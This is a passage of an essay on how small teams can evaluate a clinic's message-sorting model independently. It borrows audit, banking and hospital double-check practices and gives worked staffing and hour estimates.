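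All four have a counterpart at the clinic. The manager can read the sorter's full list of answers as well as its sensitivity, and compare 50 of those answers with the original messages. Someone can recompute the score from the raw file. The equivalent of counting the assets is counting the messages in the clinic's inbox and comparing the total with the number in the test, which takes five minutes and shows whether any messages are missing from the test.

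The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB, 2009), which oversees the auditors of listed US companies, gives the example of an office-furniture supplier where one employee has the key to a storeroom and also keeps its records. That employee could take parts and hide the loss, so the purchasing manager makes spot-checks, comparing the parts with two sets of books. The computer system prevents the storeroom employee from changing one of those sets. A small model team can easily set up a similar restriction by letting the engineer run the sorter but not edit the folder with the test labels.

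The Alaska Department of Commerce's *Segregation of Duties in a Small Office* shows how much separation two people can achieve. The clerk writes the checks and reconciles the bank statements, while the director signs the checks and reviews the reconciliations. They can work at the same time, but most payments still involve both of them.

### How well the substitutes work

Much of the evidence on these substitutes concerns fraud. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. The median loss was $84,000 in organisations that had management review, compared with $186,000 in those that didn't. In organisations that had surprise audits, the median loss was $74,000 and the typical fraud lasted 8 months, compared with $149,000 and 16 months in those that didn't.

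The controls probably don't explain all of these gaps. All 18 controls that ACFE examined were associated with lower losses, and a code of conduct was associated with a 50% lower median loss, the same as surprise audits. A code of conduct is unlikely to work as well as a surprise audit. More probably, well-run organisations have both and lose less for other reasons too. The sample also excludes frauds that nobody discovered.

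Theft is also a poor proxy for honest error. A surprise audit may deter a thief, but it can't deter an engineer who doesn't know that the test data leaked, so a check on a model is worth little unless it finds mistakes. ACFE's figures don't compare organisations that divided their duties with similar ones that used substitutes, so they can't show how much protection a small team loses by relying on substitutes.

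Most small organisations lack these controls. In ACFE's sample, 41% of organisations with fewer than 100 employees had management review and 16% had surprise audits, compared with 79% and 52% of larger ones.

### What each size of team can reach

The table shows how these substitutes, and the measures from clinical trials, banks and software testing, apply to the five kinds of independence. "In-house" means that the team needs no outside help.

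| Independence of | One person | Two people | Three to five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Outside help: a customer or another builder reviews the work | In-house for parts that only one of them built; outside help for the rest | In-house if one member stays out of the model from the start; otherwise outside help | In-house: two people who work on another product |
| Knowledge | Partly in-house: a script hides which model wrote what; outside help for a grader who doesn't know the model's style | Partly in-house: one prepares the answers and the other grades | Mostly in-house: the member who has read the fewest outputs grades | In-house: graders who have never used the model |
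| Data and timing | In-house: freeze the model, send someone the plan, test on new messages | In-house: whoever doesn't tune the model holds the test items | In-house: the same, with a log of every run | In-house: the evaluators hold the items and run the test |
| Method | Partly in-house: tests written from the specification, plus an AI reviewer | Partly in-house: each writes tests without seeing the other's | In-house: add someone with different training | In-house: the evaluators write their own scoring program |
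| Money | Out of reach in-house; outside help comes close if a customer chooses the evaluator | As for one | As for one | As for one, because all ten salaries depend on sales |

Independence of data and timing is the only kind that every team, whatever its size, can fully reach in-house. No team can reach financial independence in-house.

Adding a third person increases independence of people the most, but only if the team plans for it. All three members of the clinic's team are builders, but the team could easily have kept one of them out of building the model. If the medical director had chosen the messages by a simple rule, such as everything from the previous year, the manager would not have been a builder and could have tested the sorter.

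### The clinic's test with three people

For now, the team has to rely on the clinic and one friendly engineer for its independence. The hours below are estimates that assume half a minute to label a message and a minute for each of 240 doubtful ones.

| Step | Who does it | Estimated hours |
|---|---|---|
| Write the test plan | Engineer drafts; nurse, manager and a receptionist correct; medical director signs | 6 |
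| Freeze the sorter and check the scoring script | Engineer, with the nurse scoring ten made-up answers by hand | 3 |
| Collect and hold the new messages | Medical director | 2 |
| Label 2,400 messages without seeing the sorter's answers | A clinician from outside the team | 20 |
| Settle the doubtful labels, also blinded | A second clinician | 4 |
| Run the sorter and compute the score, once | Medical director, with the engineer's script | 1 |
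| Check the exclusions, the log and the arithmetic | An engineer from another team | 4 |
| Approve or refuse the release | Medical director | 1 |
| Keep the record | Manager | 2 |
| Total | | 43 |

The engineer should draft the plan because nobody else knows what the sorter can do. The receptionist's hour is the most valuable part of this step because adding a forgotten group, such as parents, takes only one line at this point.

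After the freeze, the engineer can't open the folder where new messages collect. The medical director can keep them, which takes no technical skill because the clinic already receives them. The two clinicians decide which messages are urgent before the sorter runs, so their judgments are blinded. Having the nurse also compare 240 pairs of explanations without knowing which model wrote them would add about six hours.

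The medical director can stop the release. The director is the best person available to hold that power, but is not neutral, because a sorter that saves nurses' time relieves pressure on the director's budget. The director should therefore get the outside engineer's notes when the team does, and read them before deciding.

The record needs to include the signed plan, the hash of the sorter's files, each clinician's original labels, every run, including any that crashed, and the decision with its reasons. It should also include the number of messages that arrived. If 2,412 arrived and the score covers 2,400, the manager has to account for the other 12.

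The three builders spend only nine of the 43 hours. Most of the rest is labelling, which a sound test would need even if the engineer did everything alone. The separation itself adds about 14 hours, which cover the second clinician, the outside engineer, the receptionist, the nurse's hand-scoring and most of the medical director's time.

### The same test with one person, or with ten

Suppose the engineer works alone and the clinic is the customer. The engineer writes the plan and emails it to the clinic with the hash. The clinic collects 500 new messages, about 41 of which should be urgent, and one of its clinicians labels them in a little over four hours. The engineer then runs the sorter once while someone from the clinic watches on a shared screen. Doubtful labels take another hour, and the plan, the run and the record take about five, for a total of roughly ten hours.

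The customer is also the only person who can stop this release. When a lone builder publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody else can stop the release, and the builder can't change that while working alone. The builder can at least report that the sorter caught 35 of 41 urgent messages at one clinic, that one clinician chose the labels, and that the builder ran the test.

A nurse who learned to program and builds the sorter alone still needs an outside clinician. The nurse can label the messages before running the sorter, then label 100 of them again two weeks later without looking at the first labels. That takes under an hour and measures how often the nurse's labels change, but it can't detect an error the nurse makes both times, such as never treating a swollen leg as urgent.

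Suppose the company has ten people: four work on the sorter, three work on a booking system, and the rest are the founder, a salesperson and an office manager. An engineer and a nurse from the booking system can evaluate the sorter. They write the plan from the sorter's specification, hold the new messages and write their own scoring program. The nurse labels the messages before the sorter runs, and a clinician at the clinic settles the doubtful cases. The first test might take 25 hours more than in the three-person version, because the evaluators have to learn what the sorter is for. Later tests should take about as long as in that version.

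At this company, different people build and evaluate the sorter, and a founder who didn't help build it can oversee both groups. But the evaluators are close colleagues of the builders, and if the sorter brings in most of the company's income, a failed test threatens the evaluators' jobs too. The company still needs an outside evaluator when a hospital is about to rely on the result.

### What to do first when time is short

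No study has compared these measures in small teams, so the order below is a judgement based on how large each problem can be and how little effort each remedy takes. The first five need no extra person, except whoever would have labelled the messages anyway.

1. Test on messages that arrived after the team froze the model.
2. Write the metric, the release threshold and the rules for exclusions on one page before the test, and send it to somebody.
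3. Log every test run, including the failures.
4. Hide the models' names whenever a person grades answers.
5. Add a check that works differently, such as tests written from the specification or an AI reviewer.
6. Get one hour from someone who knows the setting, to read the plan.
7. Have people from outside the team assign the labels.
8. Give someone who did not build the model the power to stop the release.
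9. Hire an outside evaluator.

New messages come first because leakage can inflate a score more than anything else on the list, and careful reading afterwards can't undo it. The plan comes next. It takes an hour or two, and without it the team might waste its only new messages on the wrong metric. The log takes minutes and lets a reader allow for the versions the team tried and dropped. Blinding comes fourth because the clinical evidence on it is mixed and it does nothing when a program compares labels. An AI reviewer is quick to add, but it shares too many errors with other models to rank higher.

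The hour with a knowledgeable outsider comes sixth because the other measures don't depend on finding someone with a free hour, and because the outsider can do much more with a written plan to read. There is a fair case for putting it first, since none of the first five measures would reveal that the team had forgotten parents, and a receptionist might notice that in minutes. A team that can get the hour today should do so.

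Where a team should start on the list, and how far down it should go, depend on how much harm a wrong model could do. GAO wants stronger controls where errors are more likely, and the Federal Reserve lets a bank do little more than list and monitor a model it judges immaterial. If the sorter only separated billing questions from appointment requests, the first three measures would be enough, because a mistake would annoy someone and a clerk would correct it.

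The clinic receives 40 messages a day, and about 1,200 a year are urgent. If the sorter catches 80% of the urgent messages but the team believes it catches 87%, it will miss 84 more patients a year than the team expects. The 43 hours of testing come to about half an hour per additional missed patient. If a nurse reads every message by evening, those patients wait a few extra hours, and the first seven measures are probably enough.

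For the clinic where unflagged messages wait three days, the power to stop the release should come first on the list. The team should decide who holds that power before training starts, while nobody has a launch date to defend. If it can't find someone to hold it, the team shouldn't release the sorter for that use. It can still offer the sorter to clinics where a nurse reads every message, which limits the harm without adding anyone to the team.

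### Two people who take turns

One colleague can build a model while another evaluates it, and they can swap roles for the next version. Banks rotate staff for a similar purpose. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studied a commercial bank that routinely reassigned its loan officers to different borrowers. Officers who expected to be reassigned sent more accurate reports, with more bad news about the chance of repayment, because reporting a bad loan damages an officer's career less than having a successor expose it.

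The same should hold for models. If the evaluator of version 1.0 will take over training for version 1.1, the current builder knows that a colleague will soon read every script, and so has a good reason to mention any odd exclusions now.

Rotation can also do harm. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), who also studied loan officers in *Costs of Job Rotation*, point out that rotation disciplines people only when the bank has hard information, meaning records that someone can verify. If the information is soft, the bank can't tell whether the first officer or the successor caused a loan to go bad, so each can blame the other and both have less reason to work hard. Two model builders who keep no log have the same problem when version 1.1 turns out worse than version 1.0. They should have the log, the saved labels and the frozen files in place before they start swapping roles.

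A small team can treat an engineer's holiday as a short job rotation. ACFE groups mandatory vacation with job rotation as a single control, which only 8% of the small organisations it studied had, and it lists refusal to take vacations among the warning signs associated with the largest losses. When the engineer goes away for a week, a colleague could rerun the last test from the written instructions. This takes little extra work, and if the colleague can't reproduce the score, the team has found a gap in its records.

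Rotation does not stop two people from going easy on each other. Suppose the sorter catches 166 of 200 urgent messages, or 83%, and the evaluator must settle ten doubtful labels among the misses. If the evaluator decides that six of those messages were not urgent, the result becomes 166 of 194, or 85.6%, which meets the clinic's requirement. Next month they swap roles and the other colleague is lenient in return, without the two ever discussing it.

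The Institute of Internal Auditors' *How do peer reviews fit into the QA process?* (2024) says that two organisations that review each other's audit departments fail the independence test. IIA-Australia's *Selecting an External Quality Assessment EQA Assessor* (2025) accepts that reviews rotated among three or more organisations may count as independent.

A team of two can ask an outsider to help for a few minutes. If the outsider rechecks three of the ten doubtful labels, chosen at random, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the six generous decisions is among them. One disagreement proves little, but it would be hard to dismiss the outsider being stricter in three tests in a row. It is better still for the outsider to decide all ten labels without knowing the sorter's answers, which takes perhaps ten minutes for ten messages.

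### A founder who can overrule everyone

In many small companies the founder can cancel any of these arrangements. COSO sees an advantage in such a leader because they know the business well enough to notice when a report looks wrong. But the same person can usually override the controls. Override was the main weakness in 19% of ACFE's fraud cases. Frauds by owners and executives had a median loss of $475,000 and lasted 23 months, compared with $50,000 and 8 months for frauds by ordinary employees.

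A founder who sincerely believes in the product can still spoil a test. If the model scores 83% against a pass mark of 85%, the founder may ask for one more run with a slightly different prompt, or decide that the pass mark was always arbitrary. The engineer will probably agree, because the founder is often the best-informed person in the room and also pays the salaries.

COSO's remedies include an independent board, an internal audit department and a way for staff to report wrongdoing anonymously. A company of five has no audit department, and anonymity offers little protection when only four people could have written the report. Two ideas in PCAOB's guidance suit a small team better. The first is to require two people to authorise a manual change to the accounts. The release script could likewise require separate passwords from the founder and the evaluator. The second is for board members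 to talk to managers who don't prepare the accounts. An investor or adviser could ask the nurse and the salesperson, without the founder present, whether anybody changed the plan after the results came in.

The founder can still abolish both arrangements at any time. GAO concedes that even separating duties can't fully prevent override, because people can collude. But a founder can't cancel a promise to someone outside the company alone. If the contract requires the company to send the hospital the plan before the test and the full result within a week, the founder would have to discuss an override with the hospital. Founders who trust their product have little reason to refuse such a clause, and it may help them sell the product.

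### Evaluators who turn into builders

An evaluator can lose independence without any pressure. Suppose the booking-system engineer tests version 1.0, finds that it misses messages from parents, and suggests adding 50 examples of a certain kind to the training data. If the team does so, the engineer becomes a builder too, and will be judging their own idea when they test version 1.1.

Even an evaluator who never suggests anything drifts towards the builders' view. After several rounds of reports and replies, both sides worry about the same faults and no longer think about others. If two checkers each miss 30% of flaws and their misses have a correlation of 0.2, the second catches 56% of the flaws the first missed. If working together raises the correlation to 0.7, the second catches only 21%. These correlations are invented to illustrate how a good evaluator can become much less useful while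 working just as carefully.

The team can slow this down by limiting what the evaluator tells the engineer. The evaluator reports which kinds of message failed and how often, and leaves the repairs to the engineer. The evaluator can also withhold some of the failures. For example, version 1.0 missed 26 of 200 urgent messages, and the engineer might see only 13 of them. If version 1.1 then catches 12 of those 13 but only three of the 13 hidden ones, the engineer has mostly fixed how the model handles particular messages and left the underlying weakness in place.

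If the evaluator's suggestion is too good to waste, the team should use it, record who made it, and have someone else test that part. In a company of ten, the evaluator can join the builders after two or three versions while another colleague takes over the testing. A team of two has nobody to swap in, so it should save its outside help for the version after a big repair.

### Does an evaluator need the builder's knowledge?

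Model builders often object that an outsider can't test what they don't understand, and the builders are right about part of the work. The Federal Reserve says that technical knowledge and modelling expertise make meaningful criticism possible. A receptionist, for example, can't judge whether the engineer chose a sensible training method.

But people can do much of an evaluation without knowing anything about the model. In the clinic's test, the two clinicians do 24 of the 43 hours of work. Knowing how the sorter works wouldn't help them, and knowing which messages it tends to miss would probably make their work worse.

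The evaluator can also use the builder's knowledge without hearing the builder's conclusions. Before the test, the engineer lists the five inputs most likely to break the sorter, and the evaluator tries those along with others of their own. As with an AI reviewer, the engineer's explanations can wait until after the first review. This works less well for a model so unusual that very few people understand it, because the team may have to accept a former colleague as reviewer and disclose that in the report.

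### Does separation slow a small team down?

Keeping the clinic's test separate adds about 14 hours of work, and collecting its messages takes two months. A team that releases a new version every week can't do this each time. Hospitals face a similar problem because they often require two nurses to check a dose of medicine before one of them gives it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped the second check for understandable reasons, including interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse.

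Much of the delay is waiting, though, and the engineer can build version 1.1 while messages for version 1.0 come in. The team can also reserve the full test for changes that matter. It needs two clinicians to test a new base model, even if the engineer changed only one line to install it, but not to test a new colour for the urgent flag.

Emergencies need a different rule. If the clinic changes its message form on a Friday and the sorter stops reading half the text, two months is too long to wait for a clean test. The Federal Reserve allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete if the need is urgent and the bank pays more attention to the model's limits, informs the people affected and considers tighter controls. The clinic could install the repair that evening, tell the nurses that nobody has tested it, and have them read every message within the hour until a second person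 has checked a sample on Monday. The team may start treating every release as an emergency, but logging each exception with a deadline for the missing test makes that easy to notice.

### When the second check becomes a ritual

Evidence from hospitals supports the complaint that formal checks turn into empty routine. In an independent double-check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a "primed" check, the second nurse sees or hears the answer and confirms it. Westbrook, Li and Raban (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, report on a study that observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to children in hospital. The nurses nearly always double-checked when the rules required it, but rarely independently. Primed checks brought no benefit over a single nurse's check. Zhao and colleagues note that adherence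 can exceed 90% while only about 1% of the checks are independent.

Nurses sometimes know that the second signature is a formality. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, describes it as "performative at best". One nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole process for a dose that had been right on Wednesday.

A perfunctory second check can be worse than none. Suppose one careful person working alone misses 10% of errors. Knowing that a colleague will also look, that person relaxes and misses 20%. If the colleague catches only a quarter of those, 15% of errors get through. These numbers are invented, but Zhao and colleagues warn that double-checking can shift responsibility from one person to the other and make each less attentive.

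It is unclear whether second checks work. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review of 13 studies, found too little evidence to say whether two nurses make fewer errors than one. Of the three good studies, one found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and one measured only how often nurses did it. Voluntary checks may work better. Patient Safety Learning's *Associations between double checking and medication administration errors* (2020), a summary of the study by Westbrook and colleagues, says that errors were rarer and less serious where nurses double-checked without having to. Those nurses may have asked for help when they had a real doubt, or they may have been more careful or had quieter shifts.

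A small model team should have few checks, and each should produce a result that can be compared with the builder's. Somebody can sign "I have reviewed the test" without reading it. The second person should instead, for example, recompute the sensitivity from the raw file or label 50 messages, and hand over the result before seeing the builder's. If the two sensitivities are 87.0% and 84.5%, somebody has to find out why they differ.

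The team can also test a human reviewer with planted errors, as it can an AI reviewer. Before the outside engineer reads the clinic's record, the manager could spend ten minutes putting five errors in a copy, such as a wrong total or a test message that also appears in the training data. Finding four would show that the engineer is reading carefully, while finding none would show that the second signature gives the team no assurance. The team should tell the reviewer in advance that it sometimes does this, both as a courtesy and because people read more closely when they expect to find something.
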